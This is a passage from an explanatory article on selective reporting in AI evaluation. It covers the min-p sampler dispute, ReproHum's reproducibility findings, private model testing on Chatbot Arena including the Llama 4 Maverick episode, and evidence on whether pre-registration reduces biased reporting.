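The written answers were the closest thing in this study to votes. Nguyen and colleagues reported that participants often found min-p's stories more coherent and creative. Schaeffer and co-authors sorted the answers by hand and found that more people preferred basic sampling, which was missing from the paper, than min-p. Min-p was only slightly ahead of top-p. Schaeffer could not explain why the answers disagreed with the scores, but guessed that raters judged differently when looking back over the whole study. Sorting free text takes judgment, and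 Schaeffer and co-authors already doubted the paper, but the answers are public, so anyone can repeat the sorting.

### The authors' replies and the second study

The authors accepted some of this. On 15 March 2025, after peer review had ended, they added the basic-sampling scores to the table in the paper's final version. They also posted a comment on OpenReview, the site that hosts ICLR's reviews, acknowledging some changes. Schaeffer calls the comment misleading and incomplete, and objects that the authors did not change the description of the method or the conclusions they drew from the table.

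Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second human study and published it alongside the first. The main change was a switch in software from Hugging Face's Transformers library to vLLM. They had discovered that Transformers cuts off unlikely tokens before applying the temperature. Top-p then makes its cut before a high temperature flattens the probabilities, so it avoids most of the trouble that min-p was designed to prevent. vLLM applies the temperature first, which they say is the more common order in practice.

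They changed much else at the same time. They recruited people experienced in judging AI output, used more common settings for top-p and min-p, and replaced the three short samples with one full-length story. They also gave raters 45 minutes instead of 30 and told them to mark down incoherent text. In the first study, a passage containing "water cascader down massive cavern" had earned 7 or 8 out of 10.

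The table gives the average quality scores. The printed averages and standard errors fit a group of 30 raters.

| Temperature | Diversity setting | Basic | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower | 7.4 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| 1 | Higher | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| 2 | Lower | 1.0 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | Higher | 1.3 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| 3 | Lower | 1.0 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| 3 | Higher | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Nguyen and colleagues compare the samplers at the same temperature. Min-p scores highest in every row, and in two rows (temperature 2 at the higher setting and temperature 3 at the lower one) it scores far above both other samplers. They take this as confirmation that min-p stays coherent when other methods fail, and they acknowledge that its scores at high temperatures may be lower than the best scores at low temperatures.

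Schaeffer compares each sampler's best score, which is 7.6 for min-p and 7.4 for each of the others. The standard errors are about a quarter of a point, so there is no clear difference. Schaeffer adds that nobody would choose the temperatures at which min-p pulls ahead, since every sampler's quality is lower there.

Both readings fit the table. Min-p is the better choice for someone who has to write at temperature 3, but someone free to set the temperature has little reason to care which sampler they use. Greater diversity could be a reason to raise the temperature, but the case for that depends heavily on one disputed score. The paper's table gives min-p 7.80 for diversity at temperature 2 and the higher setting, the highest in the study. Schaeffer calculates 5.80 from the posted data. If that is right, the highest diversity scores are 7.10 for min-p and 6.97 for top-p, which are practically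 the same. The later version of the paper still prints 7.80. It is also unclear what raters meant by diversity, since the earlier definition compared three stories and raters in this study had only one.

The second study improves on the first in several ways, but the authors redesigned it after seeing the first study's results. The change of software can be justified without reference to those results. The instruction to penalize incoherence is also reasonable, though it gives more weight to coherence, the quality min-p was designed to protect. A plan registered before the second study would have set these choices in advance and specified whether the test was of min-p's best score or its score at each temperature.

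### Which selection points were involved

The data and the replies don't show whether the authors made any of these choices because of the results. The table uses the eight points from the first section to list where they could have done so.

| Choice | Selection point | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out basic sampling | Rival systems (3) | A registered list of samplers, checked against the paper |
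| Giving top-p p = 0.1 | Rivals' settings (3) | A rule for settings, with equal tuning for every sampler |
| Pooling all settings in one test | Outcome measures (6) | A registered analysis that names each test |
| Summarising the written answers | Outcome measures (6) | Published counts from people who don't know which model is which |
| Redesigning the study and running it again | Whole studies (8) | Publishing both studies, as the authors did |

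By contrast, the exclusion of 16 raters looks sound. The authors built the attention check into the survey, and raters had to name a character from one of the stories, so passing did not depend on which sampler they preferred.

Selection among variants (point 4) also appears in the part of the paper where an AI model did the judging. At temperature 1, the main table gave min-p a win rate of 52.0% and top-p 50.1% against basic sampling. The full list of settings, printed in the later version, also has min-p at 50.1% and 50.4% with other fractions, and top-p at 50.2% and 50.4% with other values of p. Schaeffer notes that the main table used a higher score for min-p and a lower one for top-p. Nguyen and colleagues reply that they compared commonly used settings throughout, which would exclude the top-p setting that scored 50.4% but not the one that scored 50.2%. Each figure has a margin of error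 of about 3.7 points, so the differences among them are small enough to be noise. Publishing the full list lets readers see how close the scores are.

Tuning also matters in these AI-judged tests. Schaeffer counts about twice as many settings tried for min-p as for top-p, and ten times as many as for basic sampling. On a set of school maths problems, Schaeffer and co-authors gave every sampler the same number of tries and found roughly equal performance. When they repeated this with a different prompt format at the min-p authors' request, min-p outperformed the other samplers on two of the models.

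Schaeffer makes similar complaints about a 2026 ICLR oral on another sampler, p-less. Its human study compared p-less at temperature 2 with default sampling at temperature 1, so a reader can't tell whether raters responded to the sampler or the temperature. This account comes only from Schaeffer. He also reports that conferences rejected the min-p critique several times, and that ICML, another large conference, referred it for an ethics review over possible "insinuations of misconduct". Gelman's warning about treating selection as misconduct applies to both sides of this dispute. Schaeffer calls the min-p paper's original claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p "fabricated", while its authors explain that they searched for the term and counted many false matches. They have withdrawn the figure.

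### How many studies can anyone repeat?

Critics picked the min-p paper because something looked wrong, so it doesn't show how common such problems are. Researchers in natural language processing (the field that builds and tests language software) took a more systematic approach with ReproHum, a project to repeat human evaluations from the field's leading conference, ACL, and its journal, TACL.

In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 that contained both "human evaluation" and "participants". They removed papers without a new human evaluation, and a few whose studies would have cost over $2,000, run over a long period or needed specialists such as doctors, which left 116. Only about 5% of these gave enough public information to fill in a basic description of the study.

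They then wrote to the authors, up to three times, and got what they needed for 20 papers containing 28 experiments. To check the 5% figure, they drew 20 other papers at random from a larger set and looked for the system outputs and the form that participants had filled in. They found both for one of the 20 papers. The number of participants was clear for 14 of the 26 experiments in this sample, and the instructions were clear for three.

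Missing information like this is different from selective reporting, because an author who forgets to post the rating form may have nothing to hide. But nobody can check for selection without knowing how many people took part and what they saw.

Belz and colleagues also collected the results of earlier shared tasks, in which several teams repeat published studies and compare their findings. For five of the repeated studies, they could compare the original rankings of systems with the new ones. These studies had 13 rankings in total, each based on one quality that raters judged, such as grammar or simplicity. No study kept the same ranking on every quality. Three of the 13 rankings were identical in the repeat, three were exactly reversed, and seven fell in between.

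One of the five asked people which text they preferred and how strongly. In the repeat, native speakers reversed the original order, while other fluent speakers kept it. The original had 25 raters and the repeat had 11, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

The shared tasks have continued under the name ReproNLP. The 2025 round had an open track, where teams repeated any study they liked, and a track where they repeated studies from a fixed ReproHum list. Results from the fixed list are better evidence of how often findings can be reproduced, because a team that chooses its own study may pick one it already distrusts.

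### Flaws in every experiment

*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reports that all six experiments ReproHum selected for its first phase had at least one flaw. The experiments came from five papers, which Thomson, Reiter and Belz don't name.

| Type of flaw | Number | Experiments affected |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers or facts misreported | 4 | 2 |
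| Inappropriate exclusion of raters or scores | 3 | 3 |
| Errors in code | 3 | 2 |
| Confusing rating form | 1 | 1 |
| Breach of research ethics | 1 | 1 |

Most of these errors were unintentional. One paper reported 50 test items for each of two conditions when there were 50 in total. In one experiment, a program overwrote its own records, so a sentence with several mistakes was counted as having one. Another script would have shown raters the second system's outputs twice and never shown them the third system's. The researchers said they introduced this error when they documented their code later, so it would have affected a repeat of the study but not the original.

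The exclusions are closer to selection. In some experiments, researchers dropped participants whose answers seemed too far from what they expected, with no written cutoff. In another case, researchers kept the full set of answers only from the person they considered most experienced. If researchers expect their own system to win, discarding unexpected answers will tend to help it.

Thomson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a seventh experiment, outside the selected six. Four people scored each sentence from 0 to 2, and the researchers discarded scores too far from the median. Their cut-off was one median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of the scores from their median. If a sentence's scores are 1, 1, 2 and 0, the median is 1 and the typical distance is 0.5, so the rule discards the 2 and the 0 and leaves two raters in perfect agreement. The usual cut-off of three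 deviations would keep all four scores. A rule like this can make raters look far more consistent than they were, even if the researchers fixed it in advance.

Error and selection need different remedies. Thomson and colleagues recommend having a second person review the code, checking automatically that the outputs under comparison are distinct, and running a pilot. These steps catch errors but would not stop a researcher from leaving out an inconvenient rival. For ad hoc exclusions they recommend pre-registration, which does not catch bugs. The two problems can also combine, because researchers look harder for mistakes after a disappointing result than after a welcome one. The errors that survive may therefore favour the researchers, even if nobody intended it.

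### What the counts leave out

Three of the six selected experiments had inappropriate exclusions, but half is a poor estimate for the field. The sample is tiny and includes only experiments whose authors answered their email and shared their files. Authors with something to hide would be less likely to do so, as would authors who had lost the files. Thomson and colleagues also don't report whether each flaw helped the authors' own system, and they don't name the experiments, so readers can't look it up.

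The failed repeats also don't show whether the original results were cherry-picked. Noise can move a repeated result up or down, whereas selection should mostly make the original winner do worse the second time. Belz and colleagues measured how much scores and rankings changed, but didn't separate changes that hurt the original winner from those that helped it.

Even an exact repeat of a study would miss most kinds of selection, because it uses the same prompts, outputs and rival systems. If the original authors picked these to suit their own system, new raters will probably prefer it too. A repeat can reveal luck in the first group's votes or the effect of dropping some of them, but not a rival that the authors tested and never mentioned, or a whole study that they never published.

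Critics of the min-p paper could find the missing baseline because its authors had posted their raw scores. Many papers avoid this kind of criticism only because their authors posted no scores. Thomson and colleagues cite a similar pattern in medicine. An examination of trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020 found flaws in 44% of those with individual patient data and 2% of those without it.

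## What happened when developers could test many variants privately on Chatbot Arena?

Companies tested unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under made-up names, and most of the results never became public. By contrast, critics of the min-p paper could download the scores omitted from it. Researchers who wanted to count the unreleased models on Chatbot Arena had to visit the site and ask each one who had made it.

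### How private testing worked

A developer with an unreleased model could ask Arena, the organisation that runs the site, to add it under a label such as "kronus" or "raspberry". Visitors compared its answers with those of other models as usual, but the label they saw after voting did not identify it. Once it had enough votes, Arena privately gave the developer the model's rating and removed the model from the site. The developer could also withdraw it earlier. LMArena (2025), as the organisation then called itself, described this procedure in its leaderboard policy. Under the same policy, it shared up to 20% of the votes with developers.

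The leaderboard listed only models that the public could use, so a company could test ten variants, release the one with the highest rating, and leave no public trace of the other nine. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena explains that it used to list the released variant once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. The votes that led a developer to choose a variant therefore also counted toward that variant's first public rating.

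### Counting the private models

Eight of the 13 people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere, a Canadian company whose models compete on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues disclose this and say the project began when they noticed that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles (Arena's word for comparisons) than commercial rivals did. They wrote to Arena in November 2024 and learned in the discussions that followed that some companies were privately testing several variants.

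The main data in "The Leaderboard Illusion" cover about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. But Arena removes private tests from the records it releases, so the researchers also wrote a program that visited the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025. In each battle, the program asked both models "Who are you?" and then an easy question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so these visits should not have affected the ratings.

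After 5,864 battles, the program had found 27 private models whose answers identified them as Meta's, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. A smaller sample from the site's leaderboard for images added 16 more from Meta, for a total of 43. Another 14 models on the site gave answers that did not reveal their makers. Singh and colleagues found no private models from university labs.

These counts could be too high or too low. "Kronus" named Meta as its maker 73 times, but the evidence for "unicorn-engine-4" is a single answer. Meta publishes its Llama models for others to build on, so another company's model might also call itself Llama. A program that collects 150 battles a day will also miss some models. Arena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere from January 2025 on, and the program had found six of them by the end of March. Arena disputed many of the paper's figures, but not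 the count of 27.

Singh and colleagues also write that Meta tested all 27 variants in March alone. Their table of sampling rates shows two of them on the site in February, so testing began before March. In the abstract of the final version, for the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, they refer only to "one provider" and give no month.

Singh and colleagues never saw the ratings of the private variants, so their audit shows that Meta had 27 chances to get a lucky score but not how much it gained from them. To estimate the gain, they ran simulations and submitted models of their own.

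### How many points private testing is worth

In the second version of the paper, from May 2025, a summary box puts the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points, while the main text puts the gain from testing 20 at about 50. Both can't be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants should produce a larger gain. The 100-point figure is probably left over from the first version. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported it when the paper came out, and Arena attacked it. The 50-point figure comes from a simulation that generates votes and fits Bradley–Terry ratings to them. Arena had complained that the first simulation did not do this. Neither figure appears in the final abstract or in the text of the conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues.

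Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, fairly objects that the size of the gain in the original simulation depended on how wide a bell curve the researchers chose. The simulation drew the variants' scores from that curve and plotted the highest. For the best of ten draws to beat the average by 100 points, the scores must have a standard deviation of 65 points. Variants of a single model would then commonly differ by as much as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-2.1 did in December 2023. The later estimate requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is more plausible.

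Arena then simulated 50 identical variants, using real votes as a starting point. With 3,000 votes each, the best of them scored about 11 points too high. A hand calculation gives about 14 points. For evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating based on n votes is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes, and the highest of 50 draws should exceed the average by 2.25 standard errors. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points in an appendix because they use √(2 ln N), an upper bound that is about a quarter too high when N is 50.

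The remaining gap between 14 and 11 points may come from ties, which reduce the standard error. If 30 to 40% of votes are ties, the expected inflation falls to between 11 and 12 points. So the two sides nearly agree on how much inflation comes from luck. The table shows the expected inflation for identical variants, without the correction for ties. The last column adds 2,000 votes collected after release to the 3,000 collected before.

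| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 3,000 old and 2,000 fresh votes, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 6 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 8 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 9 points |

The two sides disagree about how to treat variants that differ in quality, as real ones do. Singh and colleagues give an example with 50 variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. They calculate a gain of about 56 points and call all of it bias. With the more exact figure of 2.25, the gain is about 47 points, of which 43 come from real quality and 4 from luck. Luck matters less here than among identical variants because the winner is usually a better model.

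Arena describes helping developers find their best model as "part of a benchmark's job", and that description fits most of those 47 points. If the company releases the winner, customers get a model that Arena's visitors prefer.

The dispute over the other developers is harder to settle. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues compare two families of models. Family A is weaker on average, but its maker tests several variants and publishes the best, while the maker of family B submits only one. A's entry can then rank above B's. Someone choosing a chatbot has no reason to object if A's entry really is better. But the ranking is not evidence that A's maker has better methods, because B's maker might have ranked higher if it had tested as many variants.

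Even the part that is luck isn't negligible on a crowded leaderboard, where a dozen points can cover several models.

### Submitting the same model twice

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that handles images and text, without telling Arena that they were the same. They also submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both former candidates for release.

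| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Difference | Other models in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies, 8B | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 17 points | 4 |
| Different variants, 32B | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 38 points | 9 |

The figures in brackets show how far each 95% interval extends above and below the estimate. Intervals this wide correspond to roughly 1,000 votes per model. With that many votes, two copies of the same model will differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point difference is not unusual (p ≈ 0.27).

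Arena said much the same. It complained that the paper had at first left out the intervals, and it gave slightly different figures for the identical copies (1069 and 1054). It pointed out that their intervals overlap, so the variation is ordinary noise. Arena is right about the noise, but this doesn't answer the criticism. Singh and colleagues knew the copies were equally good because they had submitted the same model twice. They argued that a developer who sees both scores and can publish the 1069 benefits from the noise. Choosing the higher-scoring of two copies at this level of precision raises the published score by about 6 points on average.

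Arena has a better argument when it says there is no evidence that the copies would rank differently. Its official ranks account for confidence intervals, so a model drops a place only when another is clearly better. Four models scored between the two copies, but with intervals this wide, they might all have had similar ranks. However, companies tend to announce the score, which can differ between copies of the same model.

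Overlapping intervals are also a poor test of whether two models differ. The intervals for the two 32B variants overlap too, yet the 38-point difference between them has a p-value of about 0.03, which is modest evidence of a real difference. Singh and colleagues write that they show the "extreme ends" of the scores the two variants obtained. If they chose the widest gap they saw, that selection makes the evidence weaker than the p-value suggests. The live tests included only one pair of each kind, so they illustrate how private testing could help a developer, but the arithmetic is a better guide to the size of the benefit.

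### What fresh votes do to the bias

Arena's main defence is that any bias soon disappears because new visitors keep voting after a model's release. However, the bias shrinks slowly if Arena keeps the pre-release votes in the rating. With 3,000 votes before release and 2,000 after, three-fifths of the inflation remains. Reducing it to a tenth of its original size would take 27,000 post-release votes.

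Under its May 2025 policy, Arena showed a new model to visitors most often until it had 3,000 votes, giving it a sampling weight of 5. After release, the weight was 1, or 3 if the model was among the top ten. Votes cast after release would therefore generally arrive more slowly than those from the testing period.

A rating attracts the most attention on the day a company launches the model, which is also when the old votes make up the largest share of the total. If Arena restarted each model's count at release, the first published score would not have this bias, but it would be delayed while votes came in.

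### Who could test, and who got the data

Singh and colleagues say that Arena had an "unstated policy" of letting a few favoured companies test many variants. Arena answers that it published its rules on 1 March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as the system can handle. It says that large labs submit more because they build more, and that Cohere had nine tests, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Arena did not compare Cohere's nine tests with Meta's 43, and at least some of the nine were part of Singh and colleagues' experiment.

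It is hard to establish what a small lab could have known about the rule in 2024. LMArena's old *Chatbot Arena Policy* page now states that all developers may test multiple variants, but it also contains rules dated June and July 2025, so it has changed since 2024. In its reply to the paper, Arena promised to state the rule explicitly in a future version, which suggests that it hadn't been explicit before. A rule that is open to everyone can still favour the companies that know about it. The Decoder also quotes Arena as saying that it tries to satisfy all requests "within our capacity", without explaining which requests take priority when capacity runs out.

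Private tests also give developers data. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt visitors send it, so each extra variant brings in more prompts. When Cohere increased its variants from one to three, its share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

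One dispute about these shares is over which models count as open-source. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said it should be 40.9%. The smaller figure covers only models with fully open licences, which excludes models such as Llama, whose licence has restrictions. In the paper's second version, fully open models and those with restricted licences together account for 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

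The sampling rates are more uneven. On the days when they appeared most often, models from Google and OpenAI were in 34% of the battles that the program recorded, compared with 3.4% for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab. Chance can't produce a tenfold difference with at least 100 battles a day, although a company with many models is more likely to have an unusually high maximum. Google's maximum came from "enigma", one of its private models. Arena says that it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use.

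Whether Arena data help a company climb the leaderboard is still in dispute. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model identically except that Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra Arena data brought no general improvement.

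The paper's abstract presents the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show anything definite about Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues anticipated this objection and pointed out that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with the site's rankings. But that correlation comes from models in general and may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of question. The experiment makes it plausible that training on Arena data would raise a model's rating, but by an unknown amount. It also provides no evidence that any particular company trained on the data, though Singh and colleagues think it likely.

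The dispute is also about values. According to The Decoder, Arena said that if testing and data help developers satisfy millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". Singh and colleagues worry about models that improve only on Arena. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, similarly became suspicious when a Gemini model ranked far above the rest but worked less well for him than Claude 3.5, which ranked much lower. One person's experience is weak evidence against thousands of votes, but it is a reason to ask what the voters were rewarding.

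### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, soon after the private tests. Its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*, gave the model Maverick a leaderboard score of 1417 and attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". That version entered the leaderboard in second place, but it differed from the Maverick that people could download.

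After users raised questions, Arena published more than 2,000 of the variant's battles and added the downloadable model to the site. In a statement on 8 April, quoted by Willison (2025), Arena criticised how Meta had applied the site's rules and said the company should have made it clearer that it had tuned the variant to appeal to human voters. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers in the published battles as long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. By 12 April the downloadable model ranked 32nd. AiNews reports that it was behind several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that Meta described the experimental variant as "optimized for conversationality".

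Luck in picking the best of 27 variants would add about 13 points to the score, which would hardly explain a drop of thirty places. The score of 1417 may have accurately measured how much visitors liked the experimental variant, but readers took it as the score of a different model. More votes would not have fixed this, nor would statistical corrections for picking a winner, which all assume that people will get the variant that won.

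The episode also limits Arena's argument about finding the best variant. Private testing benefits customers if the company releases the winning variant, but Meta obtained a high score with one variant and released another to the public. It mentioned the difference at launch, but in a phrase that was easy to miss. Meta has not published the scores of the 27 private variants, so it is unknown how they relate to the experimental one.

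In a *Financial Times* interview from early January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*) and that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results" (Slashdot, *'Results Were Fudged'*). He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved.

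LeCun's remark is the most direct admission from anyone senior at Meta, but he also said he had had almost no involvement with the company's language models since the first Llama, so he may have been passing on what colleagues told him. His remark fits what happened on Arena, but he didn't say whether Meta also chose among variants by their private scores.

### What Arena changed

Arena promised new rules in its statement about Maverick and again in its reply to Singh and colleagues. Its policy of 27 May 2025 introduced a "provisional" label for models whose developers had tested more than ten at once, which stayed until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release. The ten-model threshold was generous, since the best of ten identical variants gains about 10 points by chance with 3,000 votes each. Arena also promised a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that it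 had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but listed only 47 as retired.

The next version applied the label to more models. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, every model with votes from a private test starts out as "preliminary", even if its developer tested only one variant. The label now stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but the policy doesn't specify a number. Arena also lowered the minimum for a rating to 1,000 votes, though it says it typically collects more. If a developer stopped at that minimum, the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 22 points by chance.

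Other rules address the Maverick problem. A developer who wants a score before the model is generally available must publicly promise to release it within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. The developer must also confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. These rules would have forced Meta either to release the experimental variant or to give up its score, although Arena still has to notice a substitution.

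The version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* in force in late October 2026 keeps these rules and tightens the definition of a public model. The leaderboard now lists only models that are offered by the company that made them and are available worldwide.

Arena also says that it cannot pause or end a test of a public model once the test has begun, and that it will publish the score at the end. A developer therefore can't stop such a test if the early votes look bad. The May 2025 policy already had a similar rule. But a developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any time, and only the developer learns its rating. The policy doesn't forbid submitting the same model twice under two labels, as Cohere did.

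Singh and colleagues had asked for considerably more.

| Demand | Arena's policy in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private variants | Only the developer receives private scores |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, within the system's capacity |
| Disclose how many variants a developer tested | No such requirement |
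| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |
| Retire equal shares of commercial and open models | Arena decides case by case |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |

The first demand, that every score stay public, would end selective reporting on the site. A reader could then see, for example, that a model rated 1300 was the best of 27 variants, and estimate how much of its lead was luck. Singh and colleagues see no scientific reason to let developers hide scores, though they accept that private testing has legitimate uses and that a model may need to stay anonymous until its release.

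Publishing everything might lead developers to test less, or to move their tests to a private panel of raters where outsiders couldn't count them. Rivals could also learn about unreleased products from the scores. As a compromise, Arena could keep the variants' names secret but publish, with each new model, how many variants its developer had tested and what they scored. Arena could instead leave out votes from before release. This would keep a lucky result in private testing from raising the published score, and would reveal nothing about the other variants, but readers still wouldn't know how many attempts the developer had needed.

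## Does pre-registration reduce selective reporting?

Outsiders struggled to count the private models on Chatbot Arena because it kept no public record of them. Pre-registration creates a public record before a study begins. Researchers enter their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a website such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which time-stamps them. When they publish, anyone can compare the paper with the plan. In *Preregistering NLP research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer explain that researchers may still depart from the plan if they report what they changed and why.

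In the earlier example, an analyst dropped forty trivial prompts after seeing the votes, which raised model A's win rate from 53% to 57.5%. If the developer had registered a plan to count all 200 prompts, the confirmatory result, which comes from the planned analysis, would have been 53%. The analyst could still have reported the 57.5%, but only as an exploratory result, which comes from an analysis chosen after seeing the data. If the write-up left out the 53%, a reader who looked up the plan would notice.

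### Registration with and without review

Nobody reviews an ordinary registration, so the plan can be vague, and the team can drop the study without reporting the results. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result, provided that the researchers follow the plan or explain any departures. Reviewers can object to a vague analysis or an unfair comparison while the researchers can still change it. The researchers also have less reason to leave a disappointing study unpublished, because the journal has already agreed to publish it.

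*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces pre-registration to Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology who introduced it at a new journal in that field in the mid-1970s. Medicine later adopted registration on a far larger scale, and the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Registration spread slowly even in medicine. *Registration of published randomized trials* combines 19 studies and estimates that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

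### Positive results in psychology

If researchers favour positive results when they choose what to report, preventing such choices should lower the share of positive results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) tested this on the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and in each of a set of registered reports. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) compared ordinary papers with a mixture of registered reports and unreviewed registrations. A third comparison, which excluded registered reports, paired 193 studies that had earned a badge or prize for pre-registration with 193 unregistered studies on related topics from the same years.

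| Registered studies in the comparison | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Registered reports only (Scheel and colleagues) | 44% | 96% |
| Both kinds (Schäfer and Schwarz) | 64% | 79% |
| Unreviewed registrations only (193 pairs) | 69% | 68% |

The gap disappears in the last row. The registered studies there had somewhat smaller average effects, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.175). They also had larger samples (a median of 216 versus 116), which detect more true effects and so could have hidden a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result.

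None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to register. People who choose to register may already be more careful, and would report more null results anyway. Registered reports may also attract teams that expect a null result, since the journal will publish it. Comparing rows is also risky because the researchers counted different things. Scheel and colleagues counted one hypothesis per paper, while the 193-pair comparison used every relevant result in the unregistered papers, including minor ones that authors have less reason to report selectively. Still, more careful authors alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 52 points, so advance review and guaranteed publication probably account for part of it.

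Registration seems to change what researchers write down. Toth and colleagues (2021) found that 43% of registered studies had set a stopping rule in advance, compared with 2% of unregistered studies, and that 78% discussed excluded data, compared with 51%.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compares 30 large trials published before 2000 with 25 published from 2000 on. All 55 tested drugs or supplements and were funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers had registered none of the earlier trials in advance, but had registered all of the later ones before publishing. The treatment significantly improved the main outcome in 17 of the 30 earlier trials (57%) but in only 2 of the 25 later ones (8%).

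Registration required researchers to name their main outcome in advance. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that as the main outcome, about half of the trials could have been reported as successes, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. They are right to be cautious, because anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the Institute became more involved in designing trials. The trials also measured different outcomes. Ten of the 17 early successes concerned measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, whereas most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. That change can't explain the whole drop, because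 among the trials in their list that counted such events, successes still fell from 7 out of 14 to 1 out of 21.

### Registration without a plan in economics

Economists can register a trial by giving little more than notice that it will take place. They may also attach a pre-analysis plan, which sets out their hypotheses and how they will test them. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) examined whether either practice reduces selective reporting, using 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals.

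For their main test, Brodeur and colleagues looked at results close to 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. If researchers adjust their analyses until the results are significant, too many results will fall just above 1.96 and too few just below. Among results within half a standard error of the threshold, the share above it was about 2 percentage points lower in registered trials than in unregistered ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

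A plan seemed to matter more than registration alone. Among registered trials, those with a plan had a share about 10 percentage points lower than those without one. Brodeur and colleagues also estimate that a significant result was 2.1 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one if the trial was registered without a plan, and 1.4 times as likely if it was registered with one.

These differences could again come partly from the teams themselves, since a team that writes a full plan may also be more careful in general. The statistical controls covered factors such as the journal and the authors' universities, but they could not account for how careful a team was. The definition of pre-registration was also loose. It included any trial registered before its end date, and a team that registers halfway through may already have seen some of the data. Only 29 of the 314 articles met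 a stricter definition that required registration before the trial began.

The study also shows how to handle late registration. Brodeur and colleagues registered their plan after collecting the test results but before recording which trials had registrations, and they said so. They later compared registrations that discussed sample size with those that didn't, and found no pile-up above the significance threshold among those that did. They labelled this comparison exploratory because it was not in their plan. In the journal version, *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), they conclude that registrations often have no plan, or too little detail to constrain researchers.

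### When somebody checks the plan

Even a detailed plan exposes selective reporting only if somebody compares it with the published results. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with its protocol or registry entry from before the trial began, which took one to seven hours per trial. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and declare any changes.

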